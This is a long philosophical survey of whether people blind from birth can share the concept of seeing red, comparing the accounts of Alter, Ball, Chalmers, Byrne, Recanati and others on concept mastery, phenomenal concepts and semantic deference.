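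A woman blind from birth might say, "Seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing blue." On Alter's view, she has the same thought that a sighted person would express with that sentence. If she heard it from people she had reason to trust, she knows-P that it is true. But she lacks mastery of the concepts SEEING RED, SEEING ORANGE and SEEING BLUE. She presumably grasps comparative similarity as well as anyone, since she can compare voices, smells and fabrics. So she can infer that seeing blue is less like seeing red than seeing orange is, and she can contradict someone who says the opposite. If he continues to disagree, however, she can only ask more people or appeal to other things they have told her, whereas a sighted speaker could settle the matter by looking at three pieces of colored paper.

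### Discovering what one already knew

Ball replied to Alter in the journal *Mind* in October 2013. He first disputes Alter's example of the pre-Socratic philosopher. The philosopher learns many new things when he studies physics, and Ball argues that these are enough to explain why we say he makes discoveries. Alter's argument requires the philosopher to discover that matter is energy as well, but on Ball's view he already knew that.

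Ball doesn't think people can discover what they already know, leaving aside oddities such as repressed memories. Burge's patient hasn't mastered ARTHRITIS when he sees his doctor, but he doesn't discover there that arthritis is painful. Putnam could master ELM by taking a botany class, but he couldn't discover in it that elms are trees. Mary would also naturally say "I never knew what it is like to see red, but now I know", whereas it would be bizarre for the philosopher to say that he never knew that matter is energy, since he did know. Even if Mary's remark is false, we need to explain why it sounds natural, and there is nothing similar to explain in the other cases.

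Alter could appeal to his suggestion that "know" sometimes means knowledge-M. In such a context, the philosopher could truly say that he had never known that matter is energy. But he would more naturally say that he had known it for years and had only now come to *understand* it. This suggests that Alter has identified a real kind of progress but given it the wrong name. Alter also says that even if gaining mastery isn't discovery, it is progress of a kind that the knowledge argument can use. Whether he is right about that depends on what Mary's lack of mastery can show about deduction.

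### What Mary can and can't deduce

In one version of the knowledge argument, Mary reasons perfectly and knows every physical truth but can't deduce what it is like to see red, so experience must be something over and above the physical. The argument depends on a principle that connects what can be deduced with what exists. Ball considers three principles that Alter might use. Here, the A truths are those about experience and the B truths are the physical ones.

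- *Deducibility.* The A truths are nothing over and above the B truths only if an ideal reasoner who knows the B truths can come to know the A truths by reasoning alone.
- *Deducibility with mastery.* The A truths are nothing over and above the B truths only if an ideal reasoner who has mastered the concepts in both can come to know the A truths by reasoning alone from the B truths.
- *Deducibility of mastery.* The A truths are nothing over and above the B truths only if an ideal reasoner who knows the B truths can, by reasoning alone, come to know the A truths and also master the concepts in them.

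Plain deducibility is false if it covers people who haven't mastered the concepts. Suppose a woman thinks that arthritis, by definition, can occur in the ankles, knees and fingers but not in the hips. She might never work out that someone had arthritis in the hip, however much she knew about the particles in people's hip joints. It doesn't follow that arthritis is anything more than what goes on in joints.

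Requiring mastery excludes both this counterexample and Mary's case. Alter says that Mary hasn't mastered the concepts of color experience while she is in her room, so her failure is no evidence about what a reasoner with mastery could do. Deducibility of mastery does apply to her, but it also applies to the woman who is wrong about hips, and it again gives the wrong result about arthritis. Ball also finds it unmotivated. If Mary could deduce every truth about experience from physics, she would have explained experience in physical terms, and it is hard to see why her never having seen red should then count against physicalism.

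Alter partly foresaw this. In a footnote he suggests, following David Chalmers, that once Mary has seen red and mastered the concept, she still won't automatically know whether bats or Martians have experiences of that sort, even if she has a complete physical description of them. If so, an opponent of physicalism needs only deducibility with mastery. But then the argument rests on the cases of bats and Martians, and Mary's first sight of red no longer plays a part in it.

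Rabin (2013), in *Mind, Modality, and Meaning*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma he first published two years earlier. Either trivial obstacles that have no bearing on physicalism keep Mary from knowing the truths about experience, or someone removes the obstacles and she can know them. Lack of mastery is one such obstacle. Rabin illustrates this with Mary's sister Jane, who knows everyone's gender and who is married to whom, but thinks that unmarried women can be bachelors. Jane will never work out that her unmarried friend Ursula is not a bachelor, but nobody would take this to show that being a bachelor involves something beyond gender and marital status.

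To remove the obstacle, suppose that someone lets Mary out, shows her colors, brings her back and gives her a drug that makes her forget the trip. She can now imagine red. She calls the experience "wow", but doesn't remember which things cause it. Since she knows every physical truth, she knows her brain's history. She finds that her brain was in a certain state, N, whenever she looked at a tomato on her trip, and that it goes into N whenever she imagines wow, so she concludes that tomatoes cause experiences of wow. Rabin has a more elaborate version, the pincer argument, for a Mary who has never seen red but would recognize the experience if she had it. This Mary matches the thoughts she knows she is having with what her brain is doing at the time, and uses the match to work out what tomatoes would make her think.

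These arguments establish less than they seem to. Mary works out that tomatoes cause a certain experience, which she could have learned in the original story by asking someone. She also has to attend to her own imagination or thoughts, so she isn't reasoning from physical truths alone. Rabin admits that her method is partly introspective, and he leaves open whether it counts as a priori. Because the method relies on her own brain and concepts, it is unclear how it would help her work out what a bat's experience is like.

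Yousofipour (2026), in *The Constitutive Nature of Phenomenal Concepts and the Limits of Externalism*, calls the appeal to mastery a dead end, partly because he thinks it backfires. If Mary fails to deduce what red is like only because she lacks a cognitive skill, the failure is a flaw in her, and we can learn nothing about the mind from it. This is a good objection to Alter's use of Mary against physicalism, but it assumes that she has the concept without mastery. Rabin accepts that claim too. He thinks that blind people can have the concept and say truly that tomatoes cause experiences of red. Rabin uses the distinction between having a concept and mastering it to defend physicalism, while Alter uses it to preserve an argument against physicalism. A person can therefore accept what they say about blind people's concepts without taking a side on physicalism.

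### Mastery of the piano

Ball's last objection does bear on blind people, because he doubts that saying someone lacks mastery explains anything. He agrees that Mary has in some sense not mastered the concept of red. But Alter never defines mastery, and Ball tries to clarify it by comparing it with mastery of the piano.

A virtuoso plays fast and precisely, interprets the music with feeling, works well with other musicians, and can improvise, which requires at least an implicit knowledge of music theory. Lesser pianists fall short in different ways. Some play with great feeling but can't manage the hardest pieces, while others have the technique but sound wooden. Some improvise brilliantly but can't read music. So there is little to say about imperfect pianists in general. Only some of them, for example, should practice their scales. Saying that a concert went badly because the pianist had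 not fully mastered the instrument is also uninformative. Ball notes that if a friend who had been there said only this, you would take it as a rude way of saying that the performance was terrible, since he must know more than he is telling you.

Ball argues that mastery of a concept is just as mixed. It can include factual knowledge, know-how, and knowledge of what various experiences are like. It can also include knowing what other people believe and how they use a word, and being able to recognize instances and judge imaginary cases. Some abilities belong to particular concepts. For example, mastering ADDITION involves being able to add, and mastering RED involves being able to imagine seeing red things. Causal links to objects or to a community may also matter, and so may having had certain experiences.

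Because mastery is so mixed, someone can lack it in a way that doesn't affect the task at hand. A person who believes that one is a prime number has made a conceptual mistake much like the arthritis patient's, but she can still prove that there are infinitely many primes. Perhaps Mary's lack of experience is as irrelevant to her deductions as this mistake is to the proof. If Alter says that Mary gains mastery on her release, he hasn't yet chosen among the explanations philosophers were already arguing about, such as know-how and acquaintance.

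Later work has addressed parts of this. In his dissertation, Rabin rejects the views that mastery consists in holding certain beliefs, being disposed to make certain inferences, or having certain intuitions. He holds instead that someone who has mastered a concept takes certain rules to govern its use. If an account of that kind succeeded, the many abilities on Ball's list might be signs of mastery rather than parts of it. Alter returned to the subject in *Concept Mastery, Social Externalism, and Mary's New Knowledge* (2019), which describes the rival view as holding that Mary's progress consists "at least partly" in acquiring concepts of color experience. That wording allows that she also gets a better grasp of a concept she already had.

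Ball is right that "she lacks mastery" explains little by itself, but so does "he is ill" until we say what the illness is. A teacher who says that a pupil can't play from a score because he never learned to read music has given a good explanation, and reading music is one part of mastering the piano.

### The respects in which a person can master the concept of seeing red

The abilities and knowledge that go into a good grasp of SEEING RED can be sorted by whether a person blind from birth could have them.

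| Part of mastering SEEING RED | Can a person blind from birth have it? |
|---|---|
| Recognizing one's own experience as one of seeing red | No |
| Imagining seeing red | Not visually |
| Remembering seeing red | No |
| Inferring what follows if someone is seeing red | Yes |
| Explaining what causes the experience and what it leads people to do | Yes |
| Comparing it with seeing other colors | Yes, by relying on what others report |
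| Telling whether someone else is seeing red | Yes, from what they say and do, or from their brain |
| Knowing how other people use the words | Yes |

A blind vision scientist could do better than most sighted people in several of these respects. A sighted four-year-old can recognize and imagine red but can explain almost nothing about seeing it. Ball mentions a distinction that Christopher Peacocke finds in Leibniz between clear ideas, which enable a person to recognize instances, and distinct ideas, which enable her to give an informative definition. The child's idea of seeing red is clear but not distinct, and the scientist's is the reverse. Alter's standard, a grasp comparable to that of ordinary sighted people, doesn't settle which of them has the better mastery, and the answer may depend on what the mastery is for.

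A person can also have some of the abilities to recognize, imagine and remember red without having the others. A man who loses his sight at thirty may remember seeing red and still be able to imagine it, though he no longer has new experiences of red to recognize. Some sighted people report that they can't form visual images at all, yet they recognize red without difficulty. Someone blind from birth, however, lacks all three abilities because she has never seen red. This weakens Ball's complaint in the case of people blind from birth. We can generalize about them because they all lack the same three abilities, whereas imperfect pianists fall short in so many ways that they have little in common. But their lack of the experience explains why they lack the abilities, and the word "mastery" adds little to that explanation.

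Ball also doubts that concepts of experience depend on experience in any special way. Someone who has heard of elms but never seen one, he says, could equally be said to lack full mastery of ELM. There is some truth in this, but a field guide can help that person more than any book can help Mary. He can learn from it that elm leaves are lopsided at the base, and then go out and find an elm. Mary could read everything ever written about seeing red and still not know, when shown a single unlabeled patch of color, whether she was seeing red. She might work it out by elimination if she saw many colors together and knew which of them people find alike. Even then she would be inferring which experience is called "red", whereas someone who has seen red before just recognizes it.

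Comparing colors is the hardest part of mastery to classify. A blind woman can repeat that red is nearer to orange than to blue, but if she knew enough about how sighted people arrange the colors, she could also say where an unfamiliar shade belonged and answer a question that nobody had put to her before. How much of this arrangement blind people learn is an empirical question. The more of it she knows, the less her grasp of color concepts resembles Joe's grasp of H2O, and the closer she comes to differing from a sighted person only in recognizing, imagining and remembering colors.

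Alter treats those three as parts of a better grasp of a concept that blind and sighted people share. Yousofipour thinks they point to a second concept, which includes the experience itself and which no one can acquire by deferring to a community. If he is right, a blind woman could master everything that can be learned about seeing red and still not have that concept at all.

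## The view that the concept of seeing red requires having seen red

Philosophers who hold this view accept that a woman blind from birth can think about seeing red, for instance as the experience that ripe tomatoes cause in sighted people. But they hold that sighted people have another concept of the same experience, which they got by having the experience and which nobody can borrow from other speakers. Most of these philosophers accept what Putnam and Burge say about elms and arthritis, so they need to explain why this concept is different.

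### Recognizing an experience

Suppose a woman sees red for the first time and nobody tells her what the color is called. She attends to her experience, and when she sees red the next day, she can think that she is having *that* sort of experience again. On Loar's theory, her ability to recognize the experience gives her a phenomenal concept of it. She doesn't need a word for the experience or any idea of what causes it.

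Loar also holds that such a concept refers directly, which Polcyn (2007), in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, explains as conceiving of a thing as it essentially is. By contrast, someone who thinks about water usually thinks of it as the clear liquid in rivers and taps, and these features help to settle what she is thinking about, although water need not have had them. The woman doesn't pick out her experience in this way, as the one that tomatoes cause or the one that her neighbors call "seeing red". If her concept consists in an ability to recognize the experience, that would explain why a person who has never had the experience lacks the concept.

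Loar can also resist Ball's appeal to the beliefs we would naturally attribute to Mary. Loar argues in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* that the clauses we use to report beliefs reflect socially shared concepts more than how a particular person thinks of a thing. If so, we may truly say that Mary and a sighted friend both believe that tomatoes cause experiences of red, even though they think of those experiences differently.

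Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, objects that recognition is a poor guide to what a concept refers to. Two people might recognize exactly the same birds while one thinks about a particular bird and the other about its species. And if a person's concept refers to whatever she would recognize as falling under it, she can never recognize something wrongly. This matters for deference because other people can correct her use of a concept only if she can misapply it.

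### Using an experience to think about it

Block thinks that a phenomenal concept picks out a quality of experience with a sample of that quality, much as a customer might show a decorator the shade she wants by handing over a chip of paint instead of describing it. A person blind from birth has no sample of red experience to use. Block discusses phenomenal concepts in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, which tries to refute an argument for dualism that J. J. C. Smart credited to Black in 1959.

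Papineau's original account was similar. He said a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience: —", with the gap filled by an experience the thinker is having or by an imagined version of it. Carruthers and Veillet compare this to putting a word inside quotation marks to talk about the word.

Some time after seeing her first rose, Mary can correctly think that she is neither having *that* experience now nor imagining it. On Papineau's original account, her thought would have to contain the experience or an image of it, and so would always be false. He therefore revised the account.

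In the new version, Papineau begins with someone who sees an unfamiliar bird in her garden. Her visual system stores a template of it, which becomes active again when she sees the bird later or imagines it. She can use this template to think about the individual bird, its species, or her experience of seeing it. Which one she is thinking about depends largely on what sort of information she carries over to the next occasion. If she expects a missing claw next time, she is thinking about this particular bird. If she expects the next one to eat seeds too, she is thinking about the species. If she expects the thing to stop when she closes her eyes and go fuzzy when she is tired, she is thinking about her experience.

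Mary has no template for red, and so no phenomenal concept of seeing red, until a red surface has stimulated her visual system. Papineau calls this a contingent fact about human beings. Creatures born with the template could have the concept without having seen red.

Papineau accounts for Mary's thought that she isn't having the experience by adding that people can copy what they know about an experience into a mental "file" that involves no image. Mary can then think about seeing red without seeing or imagining anything red. He also points out that language requires people to open files on things they have never perceived, since otherwise they couldn't take in what others tell them. He doesn't discuss blind people here, but a woman blind from birth presumably has a file of this kind for seeing red.

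This makes it harder to say what she lacks. A man who went blind long ago may no longer be able to imagine red. Papineau allows that a file can still refer to a bird after the template has faded, and the same should hold for the man's file on seeing red. His file and the blind woman's might contain the same information and lead to the same inferences. His would have come from his own experience and hers from other people's reports, but it is unclear what his old experience still contributes to his thinking. So the case for a separate concept is strongest when a person is having the experience or can still imagine it.

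### Four concepts of one quality

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers distinguishes several concepts that Mary might use to think about what he calls phenomenal redness, which is a quality of experiences, not the color of tomatoes. The last column of the table applies his definitions to a person blind from birth.

| Concept | How it picks out the quality | Can a person blind from birth have it? |
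|---|---|---|
| Community relational concept | As the quality that red things typically cause in normal members of the thinker's community | Yes |
| Individual relational concept | As the quality that red things typically cause in the thinker | She can form the description, but nothing fits it |
| Demonstrative concept | As "this quality", while the thinker attends to it | Not for phenomenal redness, since she has no such experience to attend to |
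| Pure phenomenal concept | As the quality that it is, and not through its relation to anything else | No |

Chalmers tells these concepts apart by asking whether a thinker could learn something from discovering that two of them pick out the same quality. In her room, Mary knows that red things cause some quality of experience in other people. When she sees a tomato, she can learn which quality it is. On Chalmers's account, she gains real knowledge by connecting her community relational concept with a pure one.

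The difference between the pure concept and the demonstrative one is harder to see. Chalmers says that Mary also learns something when she connects these two. In an earlier draft, he grants that the closest she could come to saying what she learns might be "this quality is this quality", which sounds empty. He explains the difference by comparing "this quality" to "I" or "now". The phrase refers to whatever quality the speaker is attending to, so it would have referred to phenomenal greenness if Mary had been looking at grass, whereas the pure concept can only refer to phenomenal redness.

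From her relational concept alone, the blind woman also can't rule out that red things cause in sighted people the quality that grass in fact causes in them. If they did, her concept would refer to that quality instead. A sighted woman rules this out when she thinks, using the pure concept, that roses cause *this* quality.

In the same draft, Chalmers thinks the word "red" in the phrase "red experience" could express either relational concept. If it expresses the community one, everyone who uses the phrase refers to the same quality, including people with unusual color vision. But then some people may be wrong about their own experiences. Nida-Rümelin has argued from the genetics of color blindness that a few people may actually have their experiences of red and green swapped. On that reading of the phrase, one of them could say that she has had red experiences and be wrong without knowing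 it.

If this community reading is right, a blind woman who talks about experiences of red uses the same concept as sighted people who use the phrase in the same way. Ball would then be right that they share *a* concept of seeing red, and the dispute would be about whether sighted people also have a pure concept.

### Experience as part of the concept

Yousofipour thinks nobody can get the pure concept of seeing red by deference. A blind person can get the relational concept from their community, but not the pure one, because the experience is part of it. He compares this to a photograph, which even an exact description can't replace.

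One of Yousofipour's arguments uses Chalmers's Inverted Mary, who is physically just like Mary and has the same surroundings, but whose experiences of red and green are swapped. When the two women leave their rooms and see tomatoes, they form different pure concepts. Yousofipour argues that this difference can't come from their communities, since they live in the same one. But Chalmers supposes in his earlier draft that Inverted Mary's community is inverted too. A social externalist could then say that the two women's concepts differ because they defer to people with different experiences. The argument works better if Inverted Mary lives among ordinary people. She and Mary would then defer to the same speakers, but their pure concepts would still differ if Chalmers is right about such concepts.

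Yousofipour relies on Zhong's *Phenomenal Concepts, Direct Reference, and the Problem of Double Aspect* (2024) for the claim that the experience is part of the concept. Zhong finds only two ways a physicalist could explain the direct reference of phenomenal concepts. On the demonstrative approach, the concept just points at an experience. On the constitutive approach, the experience itself is how the concept presents what it refers to.

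Zhong uses visual agnosia, in which people can't recognize what they see, to argue against the demonstrative approach. In Yousofipour's account of the argument, some patients may have visual experiences of objects without being able to form phenomenal concepts of those experiences. If such a patient learned to refer to her inner state as "that state", she would be pointing at her experience but would still lack the phenomenal concept, so pointing can't be enough for having the concept. The example depends on a disputable interpretation of these patients, since it is hard to establish that they have the experiences.

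Yousofipour concludes that the constitutive approach must be right, but Zhong rejects that approach too. He argues that it would make phenomenal and physical concepts present their referent in the same way, which would undermine the physicalist's claim that the concepts are different. He concludes that physicalists who distinguish the concepts but identify the properties have no satisfactory account of direct reference. A dualist can accept all of this and still hold that experience is part of the concept. But Yousofipour presents his view as a defense of physicalism, so he needs to answer Zhong's argument.

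Yousofipour also concedes that social externalism may hold to some extent for what Chalmers calls standing phenomenal concepts, which a person can use from memory when she isn't having the experience. This is a large concession, because sighted people seldom have red in view when they talk about seeing it. A blind person may therefore be able to share all the concepts in much of what they think during such conversations.

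### Veillet and the case of Annie

Bénédicte Veillet replied to Ball and Tye in *In Defense of Phenomenal Concepts* (2012). Like Ball, she makes up a word, "red\*", which sighted people are to use for the quality of their own experience when they see red. Ball and Tye would infer that once Mary has learned the word in her room, she has the concept sighted people express with it.

Veillet argues that this doesn't follow. Annie, a novice astronomer, has the concept HESPERUS but has never heard of Phosphorus. Someone tells her only that "Phosphorus" refers to Hesperus, and she starts using the new name when she talks to other astronomers. Veillet thinks it more plausible that Annie is using it to express her old concept HESPERUS than that she has acquired the concept PHOSPHORUS. In the same way, Mary might use "red\*" to express a descriptive concept she already had, such as the concept of the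 experience people have when they see red things. Her concept would differ from theirs even though both refer to the same quality.

This gives Veillet an answer to two of Ball's arguments. When Mary says in her room that she has not experienced red\*, and says after her release that she has, the two thoughts need not be contradictory, because her word expresses a different concept the second time. And if sighted people aren't aware that their word can express two concepts, that is because they normally use it to express only one. They may also have Mary's descriptive concept, but they rarely have reason to express it.

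The comparison with Annie has a weakness, however, because she learns her new word from a single statement that links it to a name she already knows. A blind child hears "red" in many remarks about blood, traffic lights, sunsets and embarrassed faces, and over the years other people correct some of what she says with it. If Annie spent years discussing Phosphorus with astronomers and learned from them that it shines before dawn, it would be odd to insist that she still had only HESPERUS. Her case shows that a person can use a word without having the concept that others express with it, but a blind adult has learned much more about "red" than Annie has about her new word.

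Byrne (2020), in *Anti-individualism and phenomenal content*, thinks the exchange ends in a stalemate, because Veillet has shown that her two-concept interpretation is coherent, but Ball and Tye's is coherent too, and she gives no positive reason to prefer hers. Elpidorou similarly argues against Tye that even if Putnam and Burge have shown that people can have many concepts without the relevant experience, it takes a further argument to show this for phenomenal concepts.

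### Alice and Bob

Byrne proposes that people can defer to others about phenomenal concepts, but only if they have had the relevant experience. He argues for this with a less exotic example than Mary's.

Alice has normal vision, but her friend Bob is better at telling red from orange. In a gallery, she says that part of a painting is red. Bob tells her it is orange, and she accepts this because she knows he is the better judge.

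Suppose that in the gallery she also thought her experience was red\*. Like the woman with the scarf in Tye's example, she now has reason to think she was wrong about her experience too. But so far she has deferred to Bob only about paint. Byrne therefore supposes that they had earlier agreed to use the word "red\*" for the experience each of them has when seeing red. After correcting her about the painting, Bob says he bets she also wrongly called her experience "red\*".

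Byrne argues that Alice can reasonably accept this, even though Bob can't inspect her experience, because applying RED\* involves memory. When Alice judges that her experience is red\*, she is in effect judging that it is like the one from which she first formed the concept, which she may remember poorly. If she believes that Bob formed his concept from the same sort of experience, and that the painting looked much the same to both of them, it makes sense for her to trust his comparison over her own.

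Whether she should defer therefore depends on two quantities:

- how confident she is that her own judgments comparing experiences over time are more reliable than other people's;
- how confident she is that other people's experiences are like hers.

If she is more confident of her own judgments, she won't defer, and Byrne says she then has a private concept. If she is more confident that others' experiences are like hers, she will sometimes defer, and we have the same reasons as in the arthritis case to say she shares a concept with Bob. Byrne doesn't think this makes phenomenal concepts special, since Burge's patient could have refused correction too.

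A woman blind from birth has no memories of seeing red to compare with anyone else's, so she has more reason to defer than Alice does. But on Byrne's view, deferring isn't enough to give her the concept of seeing red.

### How much deference can make up for

If Burge's patient had denied that arthritis is a disease, we would be reluctant to say that he had the concept of arthritis, even if he was very willing to accept correction. Byrne infers that a person must come reasonably close to meeting the ordinary conditions for having a concept, and that deference can then make up for what is missing.

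On the theories of phenomenal concepts that Byrne favors, the relevant condition for RED\* is a relation to one's own experiences of red. Alice nearly meets it, since she has often had the experience, remembers it fairly well, and usually applies the concept correctly. Mary doesn't come close, because she has never had the experience. Byrne grants that she knows a lot about red\* and may draw many of the right inferences, but he doesn't think that this and her willingness to defer make up for having no contact with it.

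This argument depends on which condition a person has to come close to meeting. Putnam had nothing like an expert's contact with elms, but social externalists credit him with ELM because he knew enough to use the word acceptably. Mary easily meets that standard. So requiring some competence excludes her only if contact with the experience matters to having RED\* in a way that contact with elms doesn't matter to having ELM.

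Byrne does have a reason to think it matters more. If RED\* refers to an experience directly, not through a description, then no amount of information about the experience can replace having it. But Ball denies that people have such concepts. Byrne has shown how someone who already believes in phenomenal concepts can accept deference about them, which is better than having to choose between the two. His argument gives Ball much less reason to change his mind.

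Byrne also mentions a weaker way in which a concept might depend on experience. Even if a person could have the concept entirely by deferring to others, someone in the chain of deference might need to have had the experience. Ball and Tye could accept this about a blind woman, since she learned her words from people who see.

### Is it only "the quality that others call red\*"?

If Mary doesn't have the concept RED\*, she must mean something else by "red\*". Byrne suggests that she means only "the phenomenal quality that others call 'red\*'", and he offers two reasons.

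Byrne first points out that Alice can think without contradiction that red\* may not be what other people call "red\*", because she has the experience to go by and might have misunderstood the word. He finds it hard to see how Mary could think this, since she can only think about red\* by way of other people's use of the word. But someone who knows only that molybdenum is a metal would also find it hard to make sense of the thought that molybdenum may not be what others call "molybdenum", and social externalists don't conclude that his concept is only THE METAL THAT OTHERS CALL "MOLYBDENUM". So either this test doesn't show that Mary's concept is about a word, or it shows the same about his concept of molybdenum.

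Byrne's other reason concerns speakers of different languages. Burge's patient can agree about arthritis with people who have never heard the English word, so his beliefs aren't just about the disease that others call "arthritis". Byrne thinks this point has little force in Mary's case, because her access to red\* depends on the word.

This is doubtful for blind people. A blind woman in Leeds and a blind woman in Lyon both believe that blood looks red to sighted people, although one learned the word "red" and the other the word "rouge". We would naturally say that they agree, and they could discover this through an interpreter. The woman in Leeds might also briefly forget the word "red" and still wonder about the experience people have when they look at blood. Mary could also pick out the experience by the brain state that accompanies it.

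Chalmers's community relational concept is a better candidate for what these women have. It identifies the quality by what causes it in people rather than by its name, so speakers of different languages could share much the same concept. Byrne could accept this and still say that the women lack RED\*, but he could no longer support that conclusion by arguing that a blind person's thoughts about seeing red are really thoughts about a word.

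### One sentence from a blind speaker

All three views allow that the blind woman's remark, "Seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing blue," is true, that it is about the same experiences a sighted man would be talking about if he said it, and that she can know it because other people have told her.

Ball and Tye think that the woman expresses the same thought as the sighted man, and that he has no special concept of seeing red that she lacks. Alter grants that the thought may be the same, but says that the man has mastered the concepts in it and she hasn't. For those who think that one of the concepts requires the experience, whether the two express the same thought depends on what the man means. If he is using the words in Chalmers's community sense, they do. But he can also use concepts that he got from seeing the colors to think a thought that she can't have.

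Ball can agree with defenders of phenomenal concepts that while the man is looking at patches of red, orange and blue, he can think "*this* is more like *this* than like *that*", and that the woman can't, because she has no such experiences to attend to. But the defenders say that once the patches are gone, the man can still think about how the three experiences compare using concepts that no blind person has. Ball says that the concepts he has left are ones that she has too.

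## What deferring involves, and whose use of "seeing red" has authority

Suppose a woman blind from birth says, "Fire engines are red." Most philosophers in this debate would say that she is talking about the color and defers to sighted people about what "red" applies to. But they understand deferring differently. Deferring might be a readiness to accept correction, an intention she formed when she learned the word, or a special way of thinking with other people's words. Some philosophers think she can talk about red without deferring to anybody.

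### Accepting correction

Burge's patient gives up his belief about his thigh when the doctor corrects him. On the simplest account, to defer is to be disposed to respond like this, so the woman defers if she is disposed to take back her remark when sighted people tell her it is wrong.

But she might be deferring only about fire engines, and not about the word "red". Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference without Deference*, distinguish epistemic deference, roughly believing what experts say about a thing, from semantic deference, wanting a word to refer to whatever the experts use it to refer to. If a friend says that the local fire engines are yellow and the woman believes him, she has changed her mind about the fire engines, but her word "red" means what it did before. The man who called orange cushions red could already see the cushions, so his friends were correcting him about what counts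 as red. A blind speaker seldom gets a case this clear, but she would if she thought that scarlet things weren't red and changed her mind when someone told her that scarlet is a shade of red. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that Burge himself doubted that anyone can cleanly separate mistakes about a concept from mistakes about the world.

People also accept corrections they shouldn't, and reject ones they should accept. Engelhardt (2019), in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* ("DoLL" is short for division of linguistic labor), imagines a doctor who goes along with a stubborn patient's use of "arthritis" just to get on with the appointment. This doesn't make the patient an authority on the word. Engelhardt therefore looks at which corrections a speaker *ought* to accept by the norms of her community. By that standard, sighted people still have authority over the woman's use of "red" when she is too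 annoyed to listen to them.

### Intending to use a word as others do

Saul Kripke, whose *Naming and Necessity* did much to establish externalism about reference, was more interested in how a speaker first picks up a word. In his account, a name passes from one speaker to the next, and each new speaker must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention.

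Kripke was writing about names, but Cappelen and Deutsch also consider a general version, which requires a speaker to intend at some point to use an expression with the reference it has in her language. The blind woman probably met this condition as a small child, if it requires only wanting to talk about what her parents were talking about. Mark Sainsbury and Tye describe deference similarly in a 2012 book. They think it involves recognizing that other people already use a concept and wanting to use that same concept, though they admit that this description is rather over-intellectual. A language model may not be able to do this, but a three-year-old plausibly does something like it.

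This account doesn't require the woman to accept correction later, or to know who the experts are. But intending to use a word as others do doesn't guarantee that it keeps its reference. Marco Polo presumably meant to use "Madagascar" as local people did, but it came to name an island because he misunderstood what they used it for.

### Thinking with other people's words

*Deferential Concepts* (Recanati 2000) starts with a student who asks her teacher whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, and what that means. The student can use the word in a question without understanding it. Recanati had earlier explained this with a "deferential operator", a mental counterpart of quotation marks. The operator applies to a word *s* and produces a concept, R*x*(*s*), whose content is whatever *s* means to *x*, a person or a community. On this account, the blind woman would be thinking that fire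 engines are R*sighted people*("red").

Recanati thinks that this thought is different from the similar thought that fire engines have the color that sighted people call "red". He separates a concept's content, which is what it picks out, from its character, the rule by which it picks something out in a given context. When a doctor says "you" and his patient says "I", both words refer to the patient, but by different rules. In the woman's concept, the word "red" is part of the rule only. Her belief is about the color itself, so it would still be true if people had used "red" for the color of grass.

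On this account, she and a sighted friend believe the same thing about fire engines but use different concepts of red. Ball would deny that their concepts differ, but the claim that she has a concept of red at all gives him much of what he wanted. Recanati quotes David Kaplan's remark that a color-blind colleague can think that Aristotle wore a red shirt, although Kaplan's dog can't even think that Kaplan is wearing one.

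Andrew Woodfield accepted that people sometimes think in this way but denied that they always do so when they only partly understand a word. A man who reads a Czech menu and decides to have "kachna" for lunch, without knowing that it means duck, knows that he is borrowing a word. Burge's patient has no sense that he is borrowing "arthritis". People also come to understand words gradually, whereas a word is either inside quotation marks or outside them.

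Recanati grants both points. In his revised account, a public word is itself a concept as soon as someone starts to think with it, and at first its content depends on the people she got it from. As she learns more, she links it to other concepts of the same thing, and these may merge into a new concept. He doesn't claim to know how the merging works. The revised account fits the blind woman better. She has used "red" since childhood and presumably doesn't put it in mental quotation marks. Over the years she has linked it to blood, heat, danger and orange, but never to an ability to recognize red things by sight.

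Both versions imply that somebody must use the word without deferring. Recanati argues that if everyone used "elm" as Putnam did, the word would not refer to any kind of tree. Similarly, if everybody had always been blind, the woman could not have acquired a concept of red by deferring to others, though physicists in her community might have found another way to pick out the color.

Whom the rule mentions also matters. If the woman had learned "red" from a color-blind father who often mixed up red and green, her word would still mean red. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, make a similar point about Recanati's student. She relies on her teacher for information, but what "synecdoche" means when she says it depends on the best experts in rhetoric, to whom the teacher also defers. Recanati can accommodate this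 by letting *x* be the community, and the same change would improve Kripke's condition.

### Externalism without deference

Cappelen and Deutsch think all these accounts try to explain something that doesn't happen. They accept that people can share meanings while disagreeing about almost everything, but deny that this requires deferring to experts or to other speakers in general.

In their examples, people refer without deferring. Some people reject modern medicine and trust a guru about arthritis, but they can still talk about arthritis. People use the word "tall" even though there are no experts on being tall. One of the two authors was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, the word "quotation" would still mean what it does. Alfred the Anarchist asks his neighbor about the noise at night and learns that the neighbor has a new baby called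 Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and has trained himself not to form the intention that Kripke requires, but when he says he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much, he is still talking about the baby.

One could reply that Alfred defers in practice, whatever he says about himself. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that they will suppose Alfred avoids any behavior that someone counts as deferring. This answer becomes less convincing the more behavior they suppose he avoids. If Alfred kept using "Alpha" in his own way no matter what his neighbors said about who Alpha was, it would become doubtful that he was using their name.

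The accounts differ on a blind woman who learned "red" in the ordinary way but now refuses all correction about it. She is no longer disposed to accept correction, though by her community's norms she may still be someone who ought to accept it. She did once have Kripke's intention. On Recanati's revised account, her word has been deferential from the start. Cappelen and Deutsch would say that her history of talking with other people is enough. She does still seem to be talking about red when she says that fire engines are red. But if she also began calling grass and snow red, and nobody could talk her out of it, little would be left to connect her word with the color, whereas an equally stubborn sighted woman would at least have her own past sightings of red things.

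Cappelen and Deutsch add that Putnam and Burge never relied on deference. They read Putnam as saying only that people rely on experts to *find out* whether something is gold. Burge stipulates that people in the imagined community use "arthritis" differently, and he could have made the same point with a name, in an example that doesn't involve experts. Max knows a man called Alfred only as a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's twin Albert had been given that name and that job instead, Max would have been thinking about Albert.

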